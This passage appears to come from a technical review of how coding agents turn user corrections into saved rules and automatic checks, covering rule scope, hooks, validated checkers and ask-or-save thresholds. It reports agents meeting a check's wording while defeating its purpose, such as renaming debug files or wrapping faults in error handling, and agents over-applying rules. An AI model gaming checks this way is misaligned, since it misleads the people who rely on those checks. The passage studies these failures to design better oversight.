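The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An untested proposal is to compare the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the user meant the correction to last, *R* the trouble of repeating it if the agent doesn't save it, and *U* the harm an unwanted rule would do before someone removed it. Saving is the better choice when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*U*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *U*/(*R* + *U*).

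Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a correction should last. If an unwanted rule would do four times as much harm as having to repeat the correction, the agent needs to be 80% sure before saving the rule, so it should wait. Suppose the user then makes the same complaint in another session. If lasting preferences lead to a second complaint 60% of the time and one-time requests only 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 84%, and the agent should save the rule. But if an unwanted rule would do only a quarter as much harm as a repeated correction, the agent needs to be only 20% sure, and it should have saved the rule after the first complaint. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why an agent should be surer before saving "skip the tests" than before saving "delete your own scratch files".

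The harm from an unwanted rule also depends on where it is stored, because a rule in a shared file affects the whole team. It therefore makes sense for Claude to save a private note after one correction and for the team to wait for a second correction before adding a shared rule.

### Rules that spread too far

An agent *over-generalises* a correction when it turns the correction into a wider rule than the user meant, which usually leads to over-application in later tasks. Researchers often use "overgeneralisation" for both the widening of the rule and its over-application.

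Early work already treated the scope of a correction as the hard part. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts without explaining the changes. Its method, CIPHER, uses a model to infer a preference that would explain each edit, then stores that preference with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it retrieves the preferences from the most similar earlier ones and combines them. A user can therefore get informal drafts for friends and formal ones for managers without stating the difference.

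Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 and a simulated user over 200 rounds each of summarising and email writing. The user's preferences depended on the type of document, which the agent had to work out. The user had less editing to do with CIPHER than with the methods they compared it with. CIPHER uses similarity to decide where a preference applies, so it never writes down a scope. This works when a preference depends on the type of document, but similarity is a poor guide to when rules about conduct apply, as Li and colleagues' failed searches showed.

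*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how widely a model applies a single sentence of feedback. The study used three kinds of prompt and 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, such as a request to answer Python coding questions with code alone. For the Python request, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is *near-scope*, because it mentions Python but an answer in code would be absurd.

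The prompt gave the model, Mistral-7B, the feedback and an instruction to apply it only where relevant. The table's first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and 1 is the best possible score. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, so 0 is best.

| Method | Change where the feedback applies | Change where it does not |
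|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to consider whether the feedback was relevant halved the unwanted change, but the model also followed the feedback much less where it should have. C3PO, the researchers' own method, did better by training the model on examples where the feedback should apply and examples where it shouldn't, including near-scope ones. Mistral-7B is small by current standards, so the exact scores no longer matter much. Near-scope prompts are still useful because they catch a model that reacts to a keyword. For the debug-file rule, a near-scope task would be a request for a log file that the user wants to keep.

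Newer models still have the problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories about a user, then a question about another part of the user's life. A model failed if an irrelevant memory distorted its answer in at least one of three attempts. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

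Those rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and three attempts give a model three chances to fail. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. So models are most vulnerable when a memory superficially resembles the question, for example by sharing a phrase with it. Near-scope prompts expose the same weakness.

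A model that rarely uses irrelevant memories can still fail to use relevant ones. GPT-4o let irrelevant memories leak into its answers in only 13% of cases, but failed to make full use of relevant memories in 53% of the cases that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better balance, at 18% and 2%. Filtering the memories before the model saw them involved the same trade-off. A strict similarity filter cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to select the memories changed both rates less, reducing leakage to 31% and raising failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%.

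PersistBench covers chat assistants without tools, and its memories are mostly facts and beliefs. A stored correction is an instruction, so an agent may be even more likely to follow it where it doesn't belong, though this hasn't been tested. Other researchers have begun to measure the same problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks rewarded using memory and so overlooked assistants that personalise too much. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model can decide when to use a preference, as well as how.

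Companies over-generalise too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a former rule in Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to write no comments by default. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the rule helped on the whole, but it was wrong for very complex code and for users who liked comments. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code". The company cut more than 80% of the system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

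The new instruction applies everywhere, but what it requires depends on the project. Users can write their own corrections the same way. For example, "Match the level of detail in the existing documentation" is safer across projects than "write detailed documentation".

### One message, three rules

The debug-file message, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping," could lead to any of these instructions:

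- *This task:* before this session ends, delete the debug files you created.
- *This project:* in this project, before finishing any task, delete the debug files you created during it.
- *Every project:* before finishing any task, delete the debug files you created during it.

The difference shows only in later work.

| Later situation | This task | This project | Every project |
|---|---|---|---|
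| Another bug in the same project | Files remain, and the user complains again | Agent deletes them | Agent deletes them |
| A bug in a different project | Files remain | Files remain | Agent deletes them |
| A different project whose team keeps all debugging output | Files remain, as the team wants | Files remain, as the team wants | Agent deletes files the team wanted |
| The same project, when the user asks for an error log | Log remains | Agent may delete it | Agent may delete it |

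"Again" is good evidence against the first reading, but nothing in the message helps the agent choose between the other two. A reason would help, since "they keep ending up in our commits" suggests a rule for the project, while "I can't stand clutter" suggests a personal preference. Zhou and colleagues' written version isn't limited to one project, but they had two months of the user's transcripts to work from.

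The last row of the table is a problem for both lasting rules, even if they are limited to one project. Either rule needs an exception for files the user asked for. The user never mentioned one, but it is hard to imagine anyone objecting.

With that exception, the project rule is the more cautious choice. If it is too narrow, the user has to repeat the correction in the next project, which takes little effort and provides the missing evidence. In Claude Code, however, auto memory notes stay with their project, so if the first rule is saved there, the agent won't see that the correction is a repeat. A user who starts a new project every week might have to give the same correction every week, so the broader rule in the personal CLAUDE.md is probably better for them. If the agent can't tell how often the user starts new projects, it can ask.

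## When is an automatic check better than a written instruction?

Suppose the agent interprets the debug-file correction as a rule for this project: before finishing a task, delete any debug files created during it, except those the user asked for. It can write that rule in CLAUDE.md and rely on later sessions to follow it. It can also set up a check that runs regardless of what the model decides. A check is usually worth setting up when a program can detect violations, the rule has few exceptions, a violation would have serious consequences, and the written rule has already failed. The debug-file rule meets only some of these conditions.

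### What favours a check

An automatic check needs evidence of whether the agent followed an instruction, and many instructions leave none. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract 14,902 instructions from instruction files in real projects. The model classed 44% of them as explicit, concrete and visible in the files an agent produces, but in the sample the researchers reviewed by hand, only 28% qualified. "Run the linter" is a typical instruction that doesn't qualify, because it is clear but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it.

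A hook can check more than the finished code, because the harness handles every command the agent issues. One hook could record that the linter ran, and a Stop hook could keep the session open until that record exists. When a check runs therefore affects which rules it can cover.

An automatic check raises a false alarm whenever it meets an exception it wasn't written to allow. "Never push directly to the main branch" has few exceptions, and a script can recognise the command. The debug-file rule has an exception that exists only in the conversation, so a script that lists files won't find it.

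Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises against relying on CLAUDE.md to prevent serious breaches. Even a "never do this" instruction can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file Claude reads contains text planted to redirect it, so Anthropic recommends a hook or a permission setting instead. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) reports that a built-in control backs only about 4% to 16% of the security rules developers write in CLAUDE.md, depending on the standard of comparison. Neither the file nor the agent shows which rules those are, so a developer can't tell from either one whether "never read the passwords file" is enforced.

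If an agent broke a written rule, that is a reason to add an automatic check only if the agent had the rule and ignored it. If the rule was missing, unclear or never loaded, *Turn feedback into guidance* recommends fixing the text or how it reaches the agent instead. That may prevent the mistake, whereas a hook that runs at the end only catches it.

### What to leave to judgement

An automatic check is a poor fit for a rule when the user would accept several answers. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experienced developers decide which of their rules a tool should enforce. The developers mostly chose rules that would cause further failures if broken, rules about security and compliance, and preferences they were tired of repeating. One developer stopped enforcing his usual colour scheme for heatmaps because the agent might find a better one for a new kind of plot. Another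 let the agent choose its database queries but enforced the look of his charts, where he had strong preferences.

If a user's taste is definite and visible in the output, an automatic check can enforce it as well as any other rule, so taste doesn't always belong in written guidance.

Lopopolo (2026), in OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, describes a team whose agents write all the code for a product. Custom lint rules enforce naming conventions, file size limits and the permitted connections between parts of the program. The agents must also check the structure of incoming data, but they may choose which library to use for this. Lopopolo says the resulting code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, and the team accepts that.

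Some rules need knowledge that is hard to put in a script. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a change that renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The change compiles and looks like tidying, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. A test could protect that one name, but looking for changes that break outside systems takes judgement, so the team writes that broader rule in AGENTS.md for Codex's code reviewer to apply.

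In OpenAI's main evaluation, reviewers with such rules found 98% of the required problems, while a baseline found 58.3%. Srikanth doesn't give the number of cases. The rule is still prose, but a separate reviewer applies it to the finished work, so this arrangement is a compromise between guidance and enforcement. Srikanth leaves hard enforcement to tests and required approvals, and advises keeping formatting and other mechanical checks out of the written rules.

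The wording of a project policy often indicates which rules suit an automatic check. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow repositories' policies, turned all 823 mandatory rules within its scope into checks. It deliberately included none for the 166 rules that used "should". A pass-or-fail check would remove the discretion that the word allows.

### How TellOnce turns a rule into a check

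TellOnce makes this choice for every rule it learns. A model acts as a compiler, turning the rule into something the system can run, and assigns it one of four outcomes. Only the second example in the table comes from Zhou and colleagues.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | The rule is global, has no conditions or exceptions, and ordinary code can test it | "Keep every reply under 200 words" |
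| Model-based check | Judging the rule takes interpretation | "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed" |
| Guidance only | The rule is clear, but no check passes validation | "Consider two designs before choosing one" |
| Inactive | The meaning is still ambiguous | "Be careful with the important files" |

Programmatic checks cover only a narrow range of cases, such as required fields in a structured reply, word limits, and comparisons between a value and a fixed one. Most other checks need a model.

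For each check, the compiler specifies when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs and what counts as a violation. It must not simplify the rule to make checking easier. In the workaround example, the original file contains the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, though a shorter comment that gives the same reason passes. If the system never recorded the original comment, the result is "unknown", because there is nothing to compare against.

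Next, the compiler writes three to nine test cases. They must include work that follows the rule, work that breaks it, and at least one case where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call then reviews the proposal without seeing the expected answers or the compiler's reasoning. It labels every case and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The system rejects the check if there is any disagreement. If the labels agree, the system runs the check on all the cases, and every result has to match. The compiler can revise its proposal up to three times. If the check still fails, the rule becomes guidance or stays inactive.

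This procedure is demanding, but the reviewer is not fully independent. GPT-6 Luna served as both compiler and reviewer in the experiments, so the two calls could share a misreading. The compiler also writes the test cases, so an exception it leaves out, such as a log file that the user requested, is not tested.

Checks can run at three stages:

- *Before an action*, the system can reject a command or edit. The check can't use evidence that the action has yet to produce.
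- *After the agent makes or changes a file*, the system can ask for a revision but can't undo the change.
- *Before delivery*, it can hold back the reply and ask the agent to repair the work.

An "unknown" result never blocks the agent, but it doesn't count as compliance, and it can't cancel an earlier violation if the work hasn't changed. All the rules share the limit of three repair requests per user message, so one persistent violation can use up the attempts needed to fix another. The agent may appeal against a judgement once per delivery by supplying evidence, and a separate model call decides the appeal.

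Zhou and colleagues tried the compiler on 31 correctly specified rules. Nineteen of them could not be judged reliably from the event the system could observe, and the compiler correctly produced no checks for these. It produced checks for 11 of the other 12, and eight of those checks passed every validation case, so only about a quarter of the 31 rules got a fully validated check. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* reports much better results with mandatory policies, probably because project policies are more formal than corrections and because a benchmark can inspect the whole contribution.

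In a separate test, the model-based checker judged 48 pieces of work against six rules and made two false-positive errors and one false-negative. If a positive means a violation, as is usual for a checker, it raised two false alarms and missed one violation.

### The debug-file rule as an instruction, a hook and a test

The instruction could read, "Before finishing a task, delete the debug files you created during it. Keep any the user asked for." The model can apply this to a file with any name, and it can tell from the conversation that the user requested an error log.

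A hook will run even if the model has forgotten the rule, but it has to recognise a debug file by simpler means. It helps to compare the project with its state at the start, so that the user's older files don't set off the alarm. One hook can save a list of the files outside version control when the session starts. A Stop hook can then run a script like this one, which is an untested proposal:

```python
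import json, os, re, subprocess, sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
if event.get("stop_hook_active"):  # the agent has had its reminder
    sys.exit(0)

os.chdir(os.environ["CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"])
with open(".claude/files_at_start.txt") as f:
    before = set(f.read().splitlines())

now = subprocess.check_output(
    ["git", "ls-files", "--others"], text=True).splitlines()
left = [name for name in now if name not in before
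        and re.search(r"debug|scratch|\.log$", name)]

if left:
    print("Delete these if you made them only for debugging.",
          "Keep any the user asked for.", *left,
          sep="\n", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The script reminds the agent once and then lets it finish, so the reminder is tolerable even when the agent has only paused to ask a question and still needs the files. A stricter version could keep blocking, but Anthropic says Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after eight blocks in a row without progress. The hook that saves the list should run only when a new session starts. The event that triggers it also fires after compaction, and a list saved then would include the agent's own debug files among the old ones.

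If the user asked for `error.log`, this hook raises a false alarm. If its message were "Delete these files", an obedient agent would delete the log, which is worse than leaving a mess. The longer message lets the agent use what it knows from the conversation.

A test on the team's server could instead reject any commit, by a person or an agent, that contains a file with a suspicious name.

| Version | Catches | Misses | Possible false alarm | How an agent could satisfy it but miss its purpose |
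|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Any debug file the agent remembers and recognises | Files it forgets after a long task | The agent reads "debug files" too widely and deletes the requested log | Deletes the files but leaves print statements in the code |
| Hook | New files with suspicious names, including those from shell commands | `test2.py`, and print statements in existing files | The error log the user requested | Renames `debug_login.py` to `helper.py` |
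| Test | Suspicious files in a commit, whoever made them | Files that nobody commits | A sample log that the project's own tests need | Adds the file to `.gitignore` and leaves it on the disk |

Whether an agent has missed the purpose of a correction depends on why the user complained. Hiding the files from version control doesn't help a user who dislikes clutter, but it might satisfy one who only wanted to keep the files away from colleagues.

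TellOnce would probably give this rule a model-based check before delivery, because the rule has both a condition and an exception. The check could allow the log the user requested if the system gave it the user's request and a record of which files were new. For most users, the instruction plus a single reminder is sensible. The check is worth adding if debug files keep reaching the rest of the team.

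### Zoro makes the agent show its work

Zoro, the tool that Ma and colleagues built, requires the agent to provide evidence as it works. When the agent drafts a plan, a model attaches the relevant rules to each step. The developer then sets a level for each rule. A *non-strict* rule is only a reminder. For a *strict* rule, the agent must submit evidence that it complied, and for a *testable* rule it must also run a test. If the agent tries to mark a step complete too early, it gets an error listing the rules it hasn't yet shown it followed.

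For example, a developer has a strict rule that any change to the database's structure must also update the existing records. The agent adds a field and tries to move on without updating the records, so Zoro blocks it. The agent then writes the update, tests it, and submits the update and the test as proof. Afterwards the developer can add a note, such as which folder these updates belong in, and a model proposes a more precise rule for the developer to approve.

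Ma and colleagues compared four set-ups on nine large programming tasks, using the coding agent Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in AGENTS.md, 68% when they were also added to the plan, and 80% when proof was required as well. The agent ran each task only once per set-up, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The gain was largest for rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance rose from 35% to 87% for those rules and from 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself. Voria and colleagues found that instructions about running and building software were among the hardest to verify from finished files. The two results are consistent, because Zoro prompts the agent for evidence while it is still working.

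Zoro used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding. Its evidence that the agent followed a rule is also weaker than a test on the team's server, because the agent writes that evidence itself. Ma and colleagues warn that the evidence doesn't guarantee compliance, and they suggest linters and similar tools for rules that can be checked without a model.

Zoro did badly in TellOnce's experiments. On ClawArena, agents using it broke a preference in at least 99% of rounds with all three models, about as often as agents with no memory. This may be due more to the test than to the tool, because Zoro relies on a developer to choose and refine the rules it enforces, and the simulated users only supplied corrections.

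### False alarms and empty compliance

A check can also enforce the wrong reading of a rule. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the instruction files for 12 projects into 788 checks and ran them on the existing code. People reviewed 384 of the reported violations and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm.

Some of ContextCov's strictness is deliberate. It treats the instruction "Use pnpm" (a package manager) as a ban on three rival programs everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm by making the instruction more precise, whereas missed violations build up unnoticed. That depends on a developer seeing the alarm, and an agent working alone may just obey it. ContextCov is more cautious with rules that need a model's judgement, and for those it warns but never blocks.

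The conditions for using a check can be combined in a simple formula, which is an untested proposal. Let *b* be the chance that the agent breaks the written rule, *d* the share of breaches the check detects, and *f* the share of compliant work it wrongly flags. Let *H* be the harm of a breach, *A* the harm of a false alarm and *C* the cost of running the check. Adding the check is worthwhile when

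*b* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *A* + *C*.

TellOnce's model-based checker gives rough values of 96% for *d* and 8% for *f*, based on only 48 judgements. If we ignore running costs and an agent breaks a rule 45% of the time, the check is worthwhile unless a false alarm does more than about nine times the harm of a breach. If the agent breaks the rule only 5% of the time, the check is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than about 60% of the harm of a breach. The same checker can therefore help with a rule that agents often ignore and be a nuisance for one they usually follow. If breaking a rule would be disastrous, *H* is large enough to justify a check even when breaches are rare.

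An agent can also satisfy a check without doing what the user wanted. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a rule required the screen to show changes without the user having to refresh the page. The agent made the program reload the whole page automatically, which met the wording of the rule but lost the user's place. Another rule asked for examples of a component in its "default and key variants". The agent wrote only one default example, because nobody had defined a key variant.

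These agents may have misunderstood the rules rather than set out to evade them, but the shortcut passes the check either way. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes agents that wrap code in error handling instead of fixing the fault, which would pass a check that looked only for crashes.

An agent can also do damage by reading a rule too strictly. One developer in the Zoro study banned the display of personally identifiable information. The agent removed a customer ID field that she wanted to keep, and she had to add a list of what did and didn't count as personally identifiable.

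In ContextCov's results, each kind of feedback mainly improved the score from the checker that provided it. When agents received ContextCov's feedback, 88.3% of their final code changes passed all of its checks. A second model, acting as a critic, found no fault in 30.1% of those changes, barely more than the 29.2% for agents that had only the written instructions. When agents received the critic's feedback while working, the critic found no fault in 50.3% of their changes, but these agents did worse than the other two groups on ContextCov's checks.

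Sharma's outside measure is more reassuring. Agents with ContextCov solved 57.3% of the programming problems, compared with 53.0% for agents with only the instructions. The checks evidently didn't hinder the work, but a high pass rate on a check doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted.

### Moving a rule from text to enforcement

Practitioners often start with written instructions and add a check when those fail. Lopopolo's team first tried one large AGENTS.md, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date. The file is now about 100 lines long and points to other documents. "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code," Lopopolo writes. The team's lint errors include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent sees them when it needs them.

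Before the team encoded its principles this way and had agents look for code that didn't follow them, its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Over five months, the team, which started with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo gives no figures for how much the lint rules contributed, and the team had designed the project for agents from the start.

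A commenter called alex ua suggests a more explicit threshold in a discussion that webchick started on the issue tracker for Drupal, a system for building websites. A correction with a clear right answer would be labelled as a candidate for a hook, and the hook would be built after three corrections of the same kind. Mistakes that come from misunderstanding how Drupal works would not become hooks, because they depend too much on context.

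Waiting for three failures before adding an automatic check is reasonable when the problem is leftover files, but for a rule against deleting customer data, the first near miss should be enough.

Each new check needs its own test. Srikanth recommends trying a written review rule on one change that breaks it, one safe change that looks similar, and one unrelated change. The same method works for a hook. The debug-file hook could be tested on a forgotten `debug_login.py`, a requested `error.log` and an ordinary new source file. If the hook flags the log, it should remain a reminder rather than become a block.

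Once a check works, the written rule may be unnecessary. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) says it is a common mistake to repeat what a linter already enforces, because the repetition takes up context and adds little. Removing the written rule makes sense for formatting, which a tool can fix completely. The debug-file instruction should stay, because it covers files the hook can't recognise and contains the exception for files the user wants.

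## When should the agent ask before saving?

An agent can rarely be certain that a user wants a correction to last. Asking can settle this, but it takes the user's time, and asking after every correction would soon annoy them. In the 1990s, researchers worked out most of the reasoning about whether to ask, for much simpler software.

### The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes programs that learned to handle a user's email and calendar by recording what the user did. If a user filed every message from one mailing list in the same folder, the program could offer to do it for them. It compared each new message with earlier ones, predicted the user's next action and calculated its confidence in the prediction. Confidence was highest when several past cases closely resembled the new one and the user had done the same thing in all of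 them.

The program suggested an action when its confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence passed a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without approval and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. For example, a user might let the program file messages freely but make it ask before deleting any.

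The thresholds fit corrections well. Below "tell-me", the agent only fixes the current work. Between "tell-me" and "do-it", it asks whether to save a rule, and above "do-it", it saves the rule without asking.

Brandeis University's *Agents*, lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, describes two problems for agents: competence (knowing when and how to help) and trust (making the user comfortable with delegating). Maes and Kozierok argued that if a program takes on work gradually, its user has time to learn how it makes decisions. A new user of a coding agent might therefore start with a high "do-it" threshold and lower it after a few weeks of sensible proposals.

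However, few users could say whether their threshold should be 80% or 95%. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how to calculate it from the value of each possible outcome. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

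The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user has a certain goal, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if not).

Horvitz wrote similar equations for asking and for doing nothing. Acting is the best option when the user has the goal and the worst when they don't, while asking falls in between in both cases. The program should pick the option with the highest expected utility. That usually means doing nothing when the probability that the user has the goal is low, asking when it is moderate, and acting when it is high.

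The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting is lower.

### A model for corrections

The same method gives a simple proposed model for corrections, which has not been tested. Suppose the agent has fixed the current work and is considering whether to save a particular rule. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants this rule, which the agent has to estimate from the wording and context of the correction. Let *B* be the benefit of saving the rule if the user wants it, *H* the harm if the user doesn't, and *k* the burden of asking. Assume for now that the user always answers correctly.

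| Response | If the user wants the rule | If the user does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save | *B* | −*H* | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* |
| Ask | *B* − *k* | −*k* | *pB* − *k* |

Asking is better than saving when *k* < (1 − *p*)*H*, meaning the burden of the question is less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Asking is better than acknowledging when *k* < *pB*. Otherwise, the rule is too unlikely or too minor to justify a question. Rearranging these inequalities gives the two thresholds, so asking is the best choice when *p* lies between *k*/*B* and 1 − *k*/*H*.

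Suppose the debug-file problem would come up ten more times and take the user two minutes each time, or 20 minutes in all. A stored rule won't prevent every repetition. In TellOnce's diagnostic, putting the user's rules in context raised compliance by 23.4 percentage points, so we can estimate *B* as 23.4% of 20 minutes, or 4.68 minutes. Suppose also that a question takes half a minute and that an unwanted rule wastes 15 minutes before somebody removes it.

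The lower threshold is then 0.5/4.68, or about 0.11, and the upper one is 1 − 0.5/15, or about 0.97, so the agent should ask unless it is nearly certain either way. If the rule is a private note that the user can easily undo, so that *H* is only 2 minutes, the upper threshold falls to 0.75 and the agent can save silently above that.

Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumptions, in minutes | Acknowledge | Ask | Save silently |
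|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 4.68, *H* = 15, *k* = 0.5 | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Easily undone note: *H* = 2 | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Only two more recurrences: *B* = 0.94 | Below 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Costly interruption: *k* = 2.5 | Below 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| Costly interruption, easily undone note | Below 0.30 | Never | Above 0.30 |

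The last row shows that the agent should never ask when the rule is harmless and the user is busy. It should save the rule if it is more than about 30% sure and otherwise not save it. This is the same comparison as in the formula for saving after a first or second complaint, where asking wasn't an option.

The benefit also depends on how reliably the agent stores and retrieves the rule. In the same diagnostic, Mem0's memories raised compliance by only 10.9 points. With that gain, *B* drops to 2.18 minutes, and the agent should ask only if it is at least 23% sure.

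An agent that asks before saving can therefore act on weaker evidence than one that saves silently. A single complaint that suggests a 30% chance of a lasting preference justifies asking in the first two rows of the table. If a second complaint raises the chance to 84%, the agent should save the easily undone note without asking but still ask about the riskier rule.

### How much an answer is worth

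*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form of this reasoning to language models. The *value of information* of a question is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best decision the agent could make now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the burden on the user, and repeats this until no question is worth asking.

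In the model above, the value of asking is the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*H*. It is greatest when the two are equal, which is also when saving the rule and dropping it are equally good choices. With *B* = 4.68 and *H* = 15, this happens at *p* = 0.76. An agent that asked only when it found the two readings equally likely (*p* = 0.5) would miss the cases where a question helps most.

To estimate these values, Dong and colleagues had a model assign a probability to each thing the user might want, then revise those probabilities for each possible answer to a question. They kept this manageable by using only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives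 for each task. One of those alternatives was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level.

The result supports weighing the stakes as well as the uncertainty. But the researchers set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each outcome. A coding agent would have to guess both, and it might misjudge the harm of an unwanted rule as easily as the user's intention.

Multiple-choice questions are especially useful for corrections, because the agent can't tell from a "no" to a single proposed rule what the user wanted instead. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the debug-file rule should cover this project, a 30% chance that it should cover every project, and a 20% chance that it was only for this task. If each lasting rule would save 4.68 minutes, asking only about the project would save 1.84 minutes on average, after subtracting the time spent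 on the question. Offering all three choices would save 3.24 minutes, if the longer question takes no more time to read. The probabilities are invented, but offering the likely scopes should usually be better than asking "Should I remember this?"

### What the model leaves out

Users sometimes give the wrong answer because they misread the question, or say "always" while annoyed and regret it later. If one answer in ten is wrong, in either direction, the range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.11–0.97 to 0.35–0.93 in the main example. The lower end moves most because, when few of the proposed rules are wanted, mistaken approvals do more harm than the wanted rules do good.

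Users may also approve everything out of habit, which is a worse problem. If a user approves half of the rules they don't want, the range shrinks to 0.66–0.93. If they approve every proposal without reading it, asking is never worthwhile, because it has the same result as saving silently and takes an extra half-minute. Each needless question probably makes habitual approval more likely, an effect the model leaves out because it treats the burden of a question as fixed.

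*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about uncritical users, though it did not test permission prompts. It studied assistants that brought up details about the user from earlier sessions, mostly with simulated users. Both the simulated users and the people in a small pilot study left most of these details uncorrected. However, few of the details were wrong, so there was usually nothing to correct, and in one version of the experiment the simulated users corrected a substantial share of the wrong ones.

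It did find a cycle in which the assistant mentioned a remembered detail as if it were settled, the user let it pass, and the session summary carried the detail forward. An agent could repeat this cycle with a mistaken rule. If it writes "I kept this short, as you prefer" and the user doesn't object, it should not count the silence as confirmation.

The model also leaves out harm to other people. If the rule goes into a shared file, the user saves a few minutes while colleagues bear most of the harm. Counting their time in *H* raises the threshold for saving without asking, but asking this user helps only if the user knows what the colleagues want. Some changes therefore need approval no matter how confident the agent is.

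Finally, the agent can wait for a second complaint before saving or asking. This is sensible when the fault is minor and likely to recur soon.

### Asking does not replace later correction

An answer that is reliable today can be out of date next month. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) compared having the agent ask the user before it acts with having the user correct it afterward. In one example, the agent asks which drink Kate likes and stores "Coke". The next day Kate is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke without asking. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. A day later the agent brings her tea, but she now wants coffee.

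Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in online shopping and in household and office errands, such as fetching a drink. The agents learned each user's preferences over repeated tasks and then took a test without help. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. One agent could only ask questions before acting, one could only learn from corrections afterwards, and one could do both.

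| Agent | Errands, first test | Errands, after preferences changed | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the errands, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had written a confident note, it no longer detected any ambiguity, so it stopped asking even though it was consistently wrong. In the model's terms, its estimate of *p* was close to 1 when it should have been close to 0, and no threshold can correct for that error. The effect was smaller in the shopping tasks, but the agents that received corrections again did better after the change.

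Agents that could ask questions made clearly fewer mistakes in their first attempts, while the agent that relied on corrections had to get things wrong before it could learn. By the time of the tests, however, agents that could both ask and learn from corrections scored only 0.5 to 3.4 points higher than the agent that relied on corrections alone.

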